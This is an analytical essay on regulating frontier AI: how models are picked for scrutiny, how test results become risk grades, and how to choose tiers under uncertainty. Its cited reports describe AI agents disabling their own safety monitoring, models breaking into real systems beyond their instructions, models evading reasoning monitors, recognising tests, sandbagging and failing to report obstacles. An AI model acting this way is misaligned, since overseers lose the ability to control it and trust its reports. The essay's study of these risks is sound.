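*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour, and that people often discover unexpected ones after a system is deployed. Forecasts have also underestimated progress. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubled every eight months; it cut that to 4.7 months in February 2026, and newer models surpassed its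 projections.

Misjudging how fast a known ability will improve is a milder surprise than discovering a wholly new one. Testers already knew that models could break into systems and were watching for improvement. The 2023 researchers had both kinds of surprise in mind. Wholly new abilities are harder to document because nobody designs a test for an ability that no one has thought of.

Such abilities can come to light after a model has been in use for a while. *Frontier AI Regulation* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that a company has to deploy a model to a million people before it discovers some of what the model can do. Years after GPT-3 came out, one user found that a single odd string of letters made it malfunction.

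However, the same paper gives reasons not to trust an old record too much. Users who asked early models to reason step by step got markedly better answers without any change to the weights, and connecting a model to a search engine or a calculator had a similar effect. An older model can therefore become more dangerous when someone builds better tools for it. A new model also often resembles its predecessor, so some of the predecessor's record applies to it. Frontier models have less of a record than older ones, but the difference is one of degree and shrinks within months as people use the new model.

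### Danger before release

Frontier status is more informative about development risk than about deployment risk.

Being at the frontier directly raises a model's risk of theft, because a thief who can choose will want the best model available. *Frontier AI Regulation* notes that theft is feasible before deployment and expects well-resourced attackers to try harder as models become more strategically useful and harder to produce. It also gives an example of how fast weights can spread. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for access to its LLaMA model, and within a week people had posted the weights on several websites. A thief with the weights can run the model without the developer's filters and monitoring.

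Testing creates its own danger because testers often need to switch off a model's safeguards to measure what it can do, and a more capable model can do more damage without them. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes a 2026 hacking incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's best public model, and a more capable model that OpenAI had not yet released. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards to better measure the models' abilities.

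Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) that by mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks on its own. ABC News, in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), reported two further cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. Microsoft cites the loss-of-control incidents of the previous six months as proof that once-hypothetical risks are now concrete.

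The incidents show that a model can cause trouble before customers use it. They are weaker evidence that frontier models are worse than others. A list of cases can't show how often incidents happen without the number of tasks the agents carried out, and a comparison would need a similar count for older models. Companies also tend to give their newest models longer tasks and wider access, so some incidents may reflect how people used the models rather than the models themselves.

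In November 2026 Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. It also reported that many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be safely released. This is testimony from insiders, some of whom think the problem is fixable while others say training should stop. If the report is right, some of the most powerful models may stay inside the companies for a long time, and a regulator who waits for their release will not examine them during that time. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

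### Danger after release

Frontier status is a poor guide to who will use a model, what its safeguards will stop and whether the developer can still intervene.

The most obvious objection to the whole argument is that greater capability need not lead to greater harm. In the virus trial by Hong and colleagues, people with leading models completed the core tasks about as rarely as people without them. Capability can also prevent harm. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview so that they could find weaknesses in their own software. Epoch AI found that the number of serious vulnerabilities disclosed by 21 notable organisations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April 2026 and by 262% in May, though it cautions that a surge in spending on the search may explain much of this. A defender of the frontier argument can answer that attackers need the ability before they can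 do harm, and that by the time the harm shows up in statistics it is too late to prevent it. This answer is good for severe harms but weak for minor ones, because regulators can wait for evidence of those before acting.

Another objection is that newer models can behave better. In the tests by Jin and colleagues, OpenAI's defence scores rose from 65.3 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 96.3 for GPT-5.5. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that its two new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra. They scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

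Better behaviour lowers the risk from ordinary use, so a regulator should give developers credit for it. Better behaviour protects less against someone who removes the safeguards or steals the weights. Jin and colleagues found that harmful answers had not become less usable. In each of the three families with several models, the latest model gave somewhat more usable answers than the earliest when it complied with harmful requests. Models can also behave differently in tests than in deployment, as *Frontier AI Regulation* described in 2023.

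Weaker models with poor safeguards may do more damage than stronger models with good ones. Jin and colleagues scored twelve models by multiplying how often each complied with harmful requests by how usable its answers were. GPT-5.5 had the most hazardous knowledge and scored 64. DeepSeek-V4-Flash knew less but almost never refused, and it scored highest, at 76.

Open weights strengthen this objection. UK AISI explains that anyone can copy them, remove the model's safeguards and run the model unobserved. Lawfare reports an AISI finding that leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the frontier.

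A model can be well protected against one hazard and poorly against another. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had a defence score of 95.8 in the chemical and biological tests by Jin and colleagues. But TechInformed reports that when British and American government testers examined its cyber abilities, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. Kimi K3 was also much less able than the best closed models. On 41 tasks involving weaknesses in Chrome's JavaScript engine, it never ran code of its own choosing, while the strongest models in the comparison succeeded on an average of 20. A risk ranking based on ability would put Kimi K3 below those models, but one based on safeguards might put it above them.

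The best reply is that a dangerous ability usually appears first in a frontier model and reaches cheaper and less protected models later. UK AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders, and Microsoft wants governments and industry to use it to strengthen the systems attackers could target. On this view, regulators should examine frontier models even if most of the eventual damage comes from weaker ones. But this doesn't justify ignoring the weaker models, and a gap of four to seven months leaves regulators little time to act on what they find.

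### A frontier that keeps moving

A relative label like "frontier" goes out of date quickly. Epoch AI found that the best score on its general capability index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. On that index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A model that was dangerous enough to need special duties at release does not become safer when newer models outrank it.

*Frontier AI Regulation* contains a partial answer. Once a dangerous ability has been found in some models, regulators can work out which training runs are likely to produce it and cover those too, even if the resulting models are no longer the best. A relative threshold would then apply to hazards nobody has found yet, with fixed thresholds taking over once a hazard is known. This works only if somebody writes the fixed thresholds before the models drop out of the relative category.

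Falling behind the frontier reduces some of a model's dangers. An outdated model is less attractive to steal, and defenders have had time to fix the weaknesses it can exploit. But its ability to explain a dangerous laboratory procedure stays just as useful to an attacker unless someone restricts the materials the procedure requires.

### Turning ignorance into a legal category

The EU AI Act builds the frontier argument into law by attaching "systemic risk" to models that match the most advanced ones. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that this makes uncertainty a permanent part of the law instead of resolving it. In finance, systemic risk means that one institution's failure can bring down others, as in the 2008 crisis, but the Act uses the term for speculative and diffuse effects on society as a whole. Carey calls the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities recursive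 because it refers to the most advanced models without mentioning any danger, and thinks the compute threshold is no more informative about what the law is trying to prevent.

Carey also objects that developers carry out the risk assessments and help to write the code of practice, so they can steer attention towards risks that are easy to quantify. Carey cites a draft of the code that moved risks to fundamental rights from the list that developers must consider to a list they may consider. Most of the Act's duties also concern models, although much of the harm depends on the systems that companies build with them. Systems outside the high-risk category are subject to little more than transparency rules.

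A law based on a scientific assumption can also stay in force after the science changes. Carey gives the example of European fishing rules, which regulated the mesh of nets so that small fish could escape. Scientists later questioned the idea, because catching the largest fish removes the ones most likely to produce large offspring.

Khutsishvili (2025), in *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act*, makes a related objection that the Act's causal link between capabilities and systemic risk is "assumed rather than demonstrated". Part of that link now has evidence, since Ren and colleagues and Jin and colleagues both found that hazardous knowledge grows as models advance. It is still mostly an assumption that this knowledge leads to actual harm.

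Carey does not want to leave general-purpose models unregulated, and the critique applies more to some uses of the "systemic risk" category than to others. Nobody knows enough to use it as a finding that certain models are dangerous. But regulators can use it as an instruction to investigate while admitting that they don't know the danger, because a test is most valuable when the answer is unknown. The Act combines the two uses by giving models that nobody has yet assessed a name that sounds like the result of an assessment. A legislature could require the same tests and reports for "models awaiting assessment" without implying that anyone had already found a danger.

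## Grading a model's dangers from tests and expert estimates

Once a regulator has picked a model to examine, someone has to turn test results and expert opinion into a grade. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Name a harm.
2. Trace the steps that lead to it.
3. Test the model on those steps.
4. Estimate how likely the harm is and how severe it would be.
5. Compare the estimate with a boundary.

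How well tests and expert estimates work depends on how much data exists about the harm. Criminals attack computer networks every day, and victims, insurers and police keep records. Biological attacks are so rare that experts have to reason from laboratory work and a few historical cases. No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe by escaping human control, so assessors of that risk have to rely on arguments and smaller incidents.

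### Naming a harm and tracing the steps

"Cyber risk" is too vague to grade. Assessors need a specific scenario, such as a criminal group using the model to break into a hospital's network and encrypt its records, so that they can work out what the group would have to do. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their models. This biases their estimates of total risk downward, because the estimates leave out any harm that nobody listed.

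The steps of the hospital attack are well known. The attackers get into one computer, steal passwords, move from machine to machine and take over critical systems. Security teams have investigated many real break-ins, so they can build a realistic copy of a company network and have a model attack it.

Biologists can outline the steps to a biological weapon, but testers can't carry out the final steps. Testing the earlier steps requires people and laboratories, even with harmless substitutes.

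Loss of control is even harder to grade because nobody has seen the full sequence of events that would lead to it. An assessor has to imagine how a model might acquire the wrong aims, hide them and get past its developer's safeguards. Two competent assessors could list quite different steps, and there is no past case to check them against.

### The British test of GPT-6 Astra

In December 2026 UK AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range so far. A cyber range is a simulated network for practising attacks. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no weak path for models to find, and it follows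 many practices security experts recommend.

AISI ran three OpenAI models on it:

| Model | Runs that took over the network | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The two Astra models worked without human help. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), no model had completed the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network until Claude Mythos Preview did in April. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the new range to last much longer.

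The test had three main limits. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not describe what the public can get the models to do. The network had no active defenders, meaning staff who look for intruders and lock them out. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended.

The missing safeguards don't weaken the result as a measure of hazard, because a thief with the weights could also run the models without safeguards. The other two limits do weaken it. The test shows that the models can take over a well-secured network when they have something of a head start and nobody is watching, but it doesn't show how they would do against an alert security team.

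Some evidence suggests that defenders would make a difference. The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra on three sets of cyber tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model's success rate on evasion tasks was 52%, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the model improved in most other areas.

AISI said its results support OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as "Critical" for cyber capability. According to Mathrubhumi, an Indian news outlet, this rating means a model can find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities across hardened systems without step-by-step human guidance.

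Whether a model meets that description depends on what counts as "hardened". On Irregular's FrontierCyber tests, which use current commercial software and hardware with no planted weaknesses, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest group. Irregular judged that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that it could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets".

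Irregular's findings are compatible with AISI's because Irregular's case studies concern single products, such as a database and a browser engine. A company network contains many products and settings, and an attacker needs only one combination that works. But an assessor with only Irregular's results could reasonably have placed GPT-6 Astra below a boundary that it belonged above according to AISI's results.

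### Why a clean result proves less

A single success shows that a model can do a task, but a failure may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers gave it too little time, the wrong tools or poor instructions. On the earlier range, a 32-step attack on a weakly defended network, UK AISI found that models kept making progress as testers let them generate more text, in some cases up to 100 million tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy therefore don't show that it could never break in.

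Statistics adds a further difficulty. Suppose testers send a model 300 harmful requests and it refuses every one. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^300. The highest failure rate that still gives at least a 5% chance of a clean result comes from solving:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01

The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 1%. In general, the bound after n trials without a failure is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

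| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per million attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true rate may be much lower, even zero. But a popular model can easily receive a million harmful requests, and 300 clean trials can't rule out that 10,000 of them would succeed. If a harm would be catastrophic even once, a regulator would want the assurance in the last row of the table. That takes three million realistic tests, more than experts could write and check.

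Even these bounds assume that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If the testers used ten requests 30 times each, and the model always reacts to a given request in the same way, they have in effect run only ten trials, and the upper bound is 26%. Attackers also search for wording that works and share it, so the failure rate among people who know a working jailbreak can be close to 100% while the rate in the test is close to zero.

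Demonstrating success takes far fewer trials. A model with a true success rate below 78% on Zero Energy would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding in 12 out of 12 runs. At the median cost, those 12 runs cost about $2,000.

Biological tests are far more expensive. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues had 153 participants and could have missed a moderate effect. Researchers would need many more participants to detect one, and by the time they finished, developers would have released better models.

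Records that bear on loss of control are plentiful but hard to interpret. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. It later found the fourth in transcripts that this scan had missed, then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

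Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million, but a meaningful failure rate would count only the runs in which a model had both real access and a reason to use it. There must be far fewer of those, since most of the transcripts probably gave the model no chance to break into anything. The four incidents also aren't independent, because they all happened in tests built by the same outside partner.

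### Models that recognise a test

Tests of behaviour rely on a model acting the same way when nobody is testing it. But models can often distinguish a test from real use, for example when the files look artificial or a chance to misbehave is too convenient. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness.

OpenAI found more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor, according to the system card quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026). In some tests, the new model was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning, which weakens one of the main ways of checking whether a model has noticed a test.

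Evaluation awareness makes good scores ambiguous. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra respected safety and security boundaries better than GPT-5.6 Sol. A later model that scores as well as Astra could be as well behaved, or it could be better at noticing when it is being tested. Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether developers have simply taught their models to do well on alignment benchmarks, and that there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to undermine human control.

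By the rule of three, 300 clean trials put the upper bound on a model's failure rate at 1%. If the model recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those, only 30 of the trials are evidence of how it behaves in real use, and the upper bound rises to 9.5%. If it recognises every test, the trials provide no upper bound.

When a model may know that it is being tested, a regulator can trust an alarming capability result more than a reassuring one. A model that recognises Zero Energy as a test still has to break into the network to succeed, and it can't fake that. But it could fail on purpose, which testers call sandbagging.

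### An outside review of a "low" grade

Anthropic publishes its own grades for several kinds of catastrophic risk. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the full report, says that the company raised its risk grade for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the grade with a series of claims instead of a calculation. It argues that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to be severely misaligned throughout without anyone noticing. It then argues that monitoring and other barriers would probably prevent a catastrophe if the misalignment were milder, and would be "somewhat likely" to prevent one if it were severe. One limitation Anthropic lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than it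 believes.

Arguments of this kind depend on how independent the layers are. Suppose, for example, that a model has a 5% chance of being severely misaligned and the barriers would fail 20% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance of both is 1%. But a model that can fool its developer's tests may also be able to fool the monitors. If the barriers fail in every case where the tests have failed, the chance of both is 5%, even though the original figures are unchanged.

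METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of Anthropic's case in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that the risk was indeed low as of July, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

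The review was fairly lightweight. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact what they wrote, though it made no redactions. Their agreement with the grade is therefore an informed opinion about Anthropic's argument rather than an independent measurement of the models.

Their reason for agreeing matters more than the agreement, because a grade that rests on limited ability lasts only while that ability stays limited and measurable. In November another METR team published a study of the capabilities relevant to AI research, whose title describes them as "improving rapidly" and "getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to the blog post on Anthropic's report, the company's best task-based tests of automated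 research have saturated, meaning that models do so well on them that the scores no longer show further improvement.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on much more of Anthropic's private data and agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. It still found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The models could therefore have been on either side of a threshold meant to trigger action before the risk becomes high.

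### Estimating likelihood and severity

To turn test results into an estimate of risk, an assessor needs to know how many people would try to cause the harm, how often they would succeed and how much damage they would do. Cyberattacks offer the most data on all three.

Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of different kinds of attack. They divided each attack into steps and asked how AI changes the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, the chance of success and the damage. Human experts and simulated experts (language models answering the same questions) estimated these quantities from AI benchmark scores. The researchers then ran many random draws from the estimates to get a range of outcomes. In simplified form:

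expected yearly damage = attackers × attacks per attacker × P(success) × damage per success

In an invented example, 200 criminal groups each make ten attacks a year, 5% of the attacks succeed, and each success does $2 million of damage. The expected damage is $200 million a year. If AI raises the number of groups to 300, the attacks per group to 15 and the success rate to 8%, the expected damage rises to $720 million a year, which is 3.6 times as much, although none of the factors has doubled.

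Assessors can check the first figure against records of past attacks, but not the second. The least reliable step is inferring a real success rate from a benchmark score, because benchmarks rarely include defenders, and a saturated benchmark cannot distinguish the next model from the present one. Estimates of safeguards can also be wrong because assessors assume a safeguard is working when it isn't. According to the blog post on Anthropic's report, the company belatedly discovered an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the filters meant to catch dangerous requests, and revised its view of the chemical and biological risk.

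For biological attacks, assessors have to rely much more on opinion. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events. They estimated the yearly probability of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%. Assuming AI could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test, the median rose to 1.5%. It fell to 0.4% when experts also assumed safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

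The experts mostly expected AI to reach that level after 2030. Later testing suggested that OpenAI's o3 had already reached it in April 2025. The experts may still be right about how dangerous the ability would be, but they misjudged when AI would have it, which was the only part of the question that anyone could check.

The medians also hide disagreement among the experts. Suppose nine experts say 0.3% and a tenth says 10%. The median is 0.3%, but the average is about 1.3%, more than four times as high. Using the median discards useful information if the tenth expert knows something the others don't, but using the average gives that expert far too much influence if they are wrong. Because the choice of method affects the grade, whoever commissions a survey should decide how to combine the answers before seeing them.

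Both methods start from a harm that somebody has already described, whereas Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, concentrate on harms not yet described. They divide possible catastrophes into three groups: those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not yet seen, and those that nobody has imagined. In their proposal, one team writes detailed scenarios and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimates how likely each one is and what it would cost. Officials combine the results, and the process repeats.

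Their mathematical model borrows from insurance, where the total loss over a period is the sum of the losses from a random number of events. In its simplest form:

expected yearly loss = expected number of events per year × average loss per event

An analyst who relies only on history would give an AI-assisted attack on a regional power grid a rate of zero if none has happened. If underwriters read a scenario and estimate one such attack in 200 years at a cost of $20 billion, the expected loss is $100 million a year. (These figures are invented.)

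Carpenter and colleagues want the scenario writers and the underwriters to work independently. This seems wise, because someone who has spent weeks making a disaster vivid is a poor judge of its probability. They also want scenarios to include the measures that could stop the disaster, so that the underwriters don't assess the risk of an attack as though nobody would respond. They think the process can curb excessive pessimism as well as complacency, since the underwriters have to estimate how probable each alarming scenario is.

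The precedent for using underwriters' estimates is American terrorism-insurance law, under which insurers estimate the severity of an attack but not its likelihood. The government gives them a detailed scenario, such as a radioactive car bomb exploding in central Atlanta at 11 o'clock on a Tuesday, and asks for their likely losses. Insurers can estimate these because they know what buildings and medical care cost. No comparable knowledge exists about how often an AI system would escape control, so the underwriters' figure for that would be as much of a guess as anyone else's.

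### Comparing an estimate with a boundary

Other industries state the limit of acceptable risk as a number. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites American aviation rules, under which failures that would prevent a safe landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight hour. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence from flight testing alone would take about three billion hours without such a failure. Engineers instead test components separately and combine their failure rates, which works because they understand how the parts of an aircraft interact. AI researchers have no similar understanding of the parts of a large model.

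A model's grade can also depend on the unit of measurement. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above one in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. Suppose an epidemic that kills 100,000 people has a yearly probability of 1.5%, the higher of the expert medians. The expected toll is 1,500 deaths a year among 8.2 billion people, or about one in 5.5 million for each person, which is well within the "broadly acceptable" range. If the epidemic killed ten million, the individual risk would be about one in 55,000, between the two limits. Few people would call a 1.5% yearly chance of 100,000 deaths acceptable, so a limit on individual risk is a poor guide to catastrophes. Koessler and colleagues therefore want regulators to decide which type of risk a threshold covers before they choose its level.

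When assessors lack reliable numbers, they often use a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other. Each cell has a colour or a label such as "low" or "medium". *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Louis Anthony Cox, 2008) showed that the grid can put risks in the wrong order.

The simplest matrix has two scales from 0 to 1, each divided at 0.5. A hazard is "low" if both values are below 0.5, "medium" if only one is above it, and "high" if both are.

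| Hazard | Likelihood | Severity | Likelihood × severity | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.14 | Low |
| B | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.09 | Medium |

Hazard A is the larger risk but gets the lower rating. For both hazards, likelihood and severity add up to 0.75, and the matrix misorders every pair of hazards with that sum and different ratings. Those rated "low" have likelihoods between 0.25 and 0.5, and their likelihood times severity is at least 0.125. For those rated "medium", the product is always below 0.125. A regulator who used the matrix to compare hazards like these would do worse than one who tossed a coin.

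Cox found that this happens when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, so that common harms are mild and severe ones are rare. Frontier AI probably fits this pattern, since errors and small scams are frequent and engineered epidemics would be rare. Matrices also give the same rating to very different risks. With the same cut, a hazard at 0.01 on both scales and one at 0.49 on both are rated "low", though likelihood times severity is 2,400 times as large for the second. Adding more cells reduces this problem but does not remove it.

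Multiplying the numbers and comparing the product with a boundary avoids Cox's reversal, but it requires numbers that the assessor lacked. Koessler and colleagues therefore propose that regulators or companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, then use risk models to work out which capabilities would exceed it, and rely mainly on the resulting capability thresholds. A company could then check whether a model can, for example, take over a hardened network unaided, which AISI can test, without calculating the probability of a disaster each time. The threshold would still depend on an uncertain risk estimate, but experts could debate that estimate openly before a decision about a particular product depended on it.

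### Whether rough estimates improve decisions

Some critics think the whole procedure produces unreasonable confidence. Barnett and Thiergart make one of the more detailed cases. They are researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), they argue that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper one, and that tests cannot reliably forecast what future models will do or assess the risks from autonomous systems.

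In *Declare and Justify* (2024), the same two researchers list what must be true for a reassuring test result to be meaningful. The assessors must have thought of every important threat, the test tasks must be good proxies for the real ones, and the testers must have brought out the model's full ability. The researchers argue that developers can't currently justify many of these assumptions, and that regulators should require a halt to development when the justification is inadequate.

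The evidence from 2026 mostly supports MIRI's first point. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures showed little about what the next model could do, and METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk. Whether a halt is the right response also depends on how much harm it would prevent and what would be lost.

The case for rough estimates is that regulators and companies will make decisions even without better ones. A company that releases a model has accepted some level of risk, even if nobody has written down a figure. Koessler and colleagues argue that thresholds set beforehand can stop a company from deciding that a risk is acceptable just because it wants to release the product. They acknowledge that a threshold creates an incentive to produce artificially low estimates, so an outside body would need to check the figures. They think estimates should inform a decision but not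 determine it.

Rough estimates work best for comparing safeguards. If an assessor estimates the risk of a biological attack by multiplying a chain of probabilities, a filter that halves the chance of a dangerous answer halves the total risk, whatever the other factors are. The assessor can be wrong by a factor of 100 about how many people want to build a weapon and still be right that this filter reduces risk more than one that cuts the same chance by a tenth.

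Even a wide range of estimates can be enough to decide whether a safeguard is worth its price. If experts put the expected harm from a model between $100 million and $10 billion, a $20 million filter that halves the harm prevents at least $50 million of it, so the filter is worth buying even if the lowest estimate is right.

The same range cannot determine the grade if the boundary between two tiers is $1 billion. In such cases, some companies put the model in the higher tier as a precaution. MIRI's objection is therefore strongest against a confident "low" grade, which requires the entire range to be below the boundary, including the part that comes from harms nobody has listed. No one has a method that could show this for loss of control.

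## Choosing a tier when the evidence does not settle it

When the risk estimates for a model fall on both sides of a boundary between tiers, the regulator still has to choose one. The tier it uses in such cases is the default tier. If a law names no default, whoever grades the model decides each doubtful case, and similar models can end up with different duties.

When researchers have barely studied the dangers, the default tier determines most models' grades. If tests give a clear answer for 20 models out of 100, the other 80 get the default. Changing the default would then change most of the grades, far more than moving the boundary between tiers would.

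Good studies in biology can still leave a grade open. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on tasks done at a computer, some with language models and others with only the internet. The models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, models hardly changed how many people finished. But participants with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 monitored steps, and 68.8% of them grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% of the others. A regulator could cite the first study to support a high grade and the main result of the second to support a low one.

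### Four rules for doubtful cases

Under a high default, the developer of a model whose tier is uncertain has the heavier duties until someone shows that the model belongs in a lower tier. The EU's compute presumption works this way. The developer has a reason to pay for tests, because the evidence could reduce its duties. It also has a reason to choose tests that its model will pass, so someone else has to check them.

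Placing a model in a low tier by default gives its developer a reason not to test it thoroughly. Alarming results would move the model to a higher tier and add to the developer's duties, while reassuring results would leave it in the same tier.

A regulator can assign a model a provisional tier for a fixed time, such as six months, after which it has to decide. The deadline keeps a temporary grade from becoming permanent through neglect. But if the evidence is still inconclusive by then, the law needs another default. Moving the model to the lower tier would reward the developer for delaying, while keeping it in the higher tier would give a slow regulator no reason to hurry.

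The effect of withholding a tier until the tests are done depends on what the developer may do in the meantime. If the developer can't release the model, it is under tighter control than most models that have a tier. If the developer can release it, withholding a tier has much the same effect as assigning a low one by default. Withholding a tier also means that nobody has a duty to guard the weights during testing.

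Caputo and colleagues propose building some of the caution into the boundary, using safety buffers that are wider where measurement is poorer and wider again in the higher tiers. For example, if the boundary is $1 billion of expected harm and estimates could be too low by a factor of three, any model with an estimate above $333 million goes into the higher tier. This settles many borderline cases by a formula that everyone can see in advance. But it works only if assessors know roughly how wrong they might be, which they don't for loss of control.

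### The cost of each mistake

Let C_over be the loss from grading a model too high, C_under the loss from grading it too low, and p the probability that the model belongs in the higher tier.

Choosing the higher tier is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_over. Choosing the lower tier has an expected cost of p × C_under. The higher tier is the cheaper choice when:

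p × C_under > (1 − p) × C_over

Solving for p gives the cut-off:

p > C_over / (C_over + C_under)

In an invented example, grading a model too high costs $50 million (C_over) and grading it too low costs $5 billion (C_under). The cut-off is 50 / 5,050, or about 1%. The regulator should then choose the higher tier even for a model with a 98% chance of belonging in the lower one, because the remaining 2% is above the cut-off.

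| Probability that the model belongs in the higher tier | Expected cost of choosing the higher tier | Expected cost of choosing the lower tier | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $50 million | $5 million | Lower tier |
| 1% | $49.5 million | $50 million | Almost equal |
| 10% | $45 million | $500 million | Higher tier |

If expert estimates run from 0.1% to 10%, they fall on both sides of the cut-off, so two careful regulators could agree on the formula and both costs and still reach opposite decisions. Averaging the estimates doesn't help much. Estimates of 0.1%, 0.3%, 1%, 3% and 10% average 2.9%, which favours the higher tier. Without the highest estimate the average is 1.1%, almost exactly at the cut-off, and without the two highest it is 0.5%, which favours the lower tier.

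The costs are no easier to estimate. C_under includes only the harm that the higher tier would prevent. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $500 billion and a model that belongs in the higher tier raises its probability by two percentage points. If the heavier duties remove half of that increase, C_under is $5 billion. If they remove only a twentieth, C_under is $500 million and the cut-off rises to 9%. A danger doesn't justify a higher tier, however frightening it is, if the tier's duties would do little to reduce it.

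C_over should include the benefits that people lose when a useful model is delayed or restricted. Caputo and colleagues agree that benefits matter but think they are still too hard to compare with risks, so they would focus tiers on harm for now. Leaving out these benefits lowers the cut-off. If the heavier duties cost the developer $50 million and the public another $450 million, the cut-off is 9% with the public's loss included and 1% without it.

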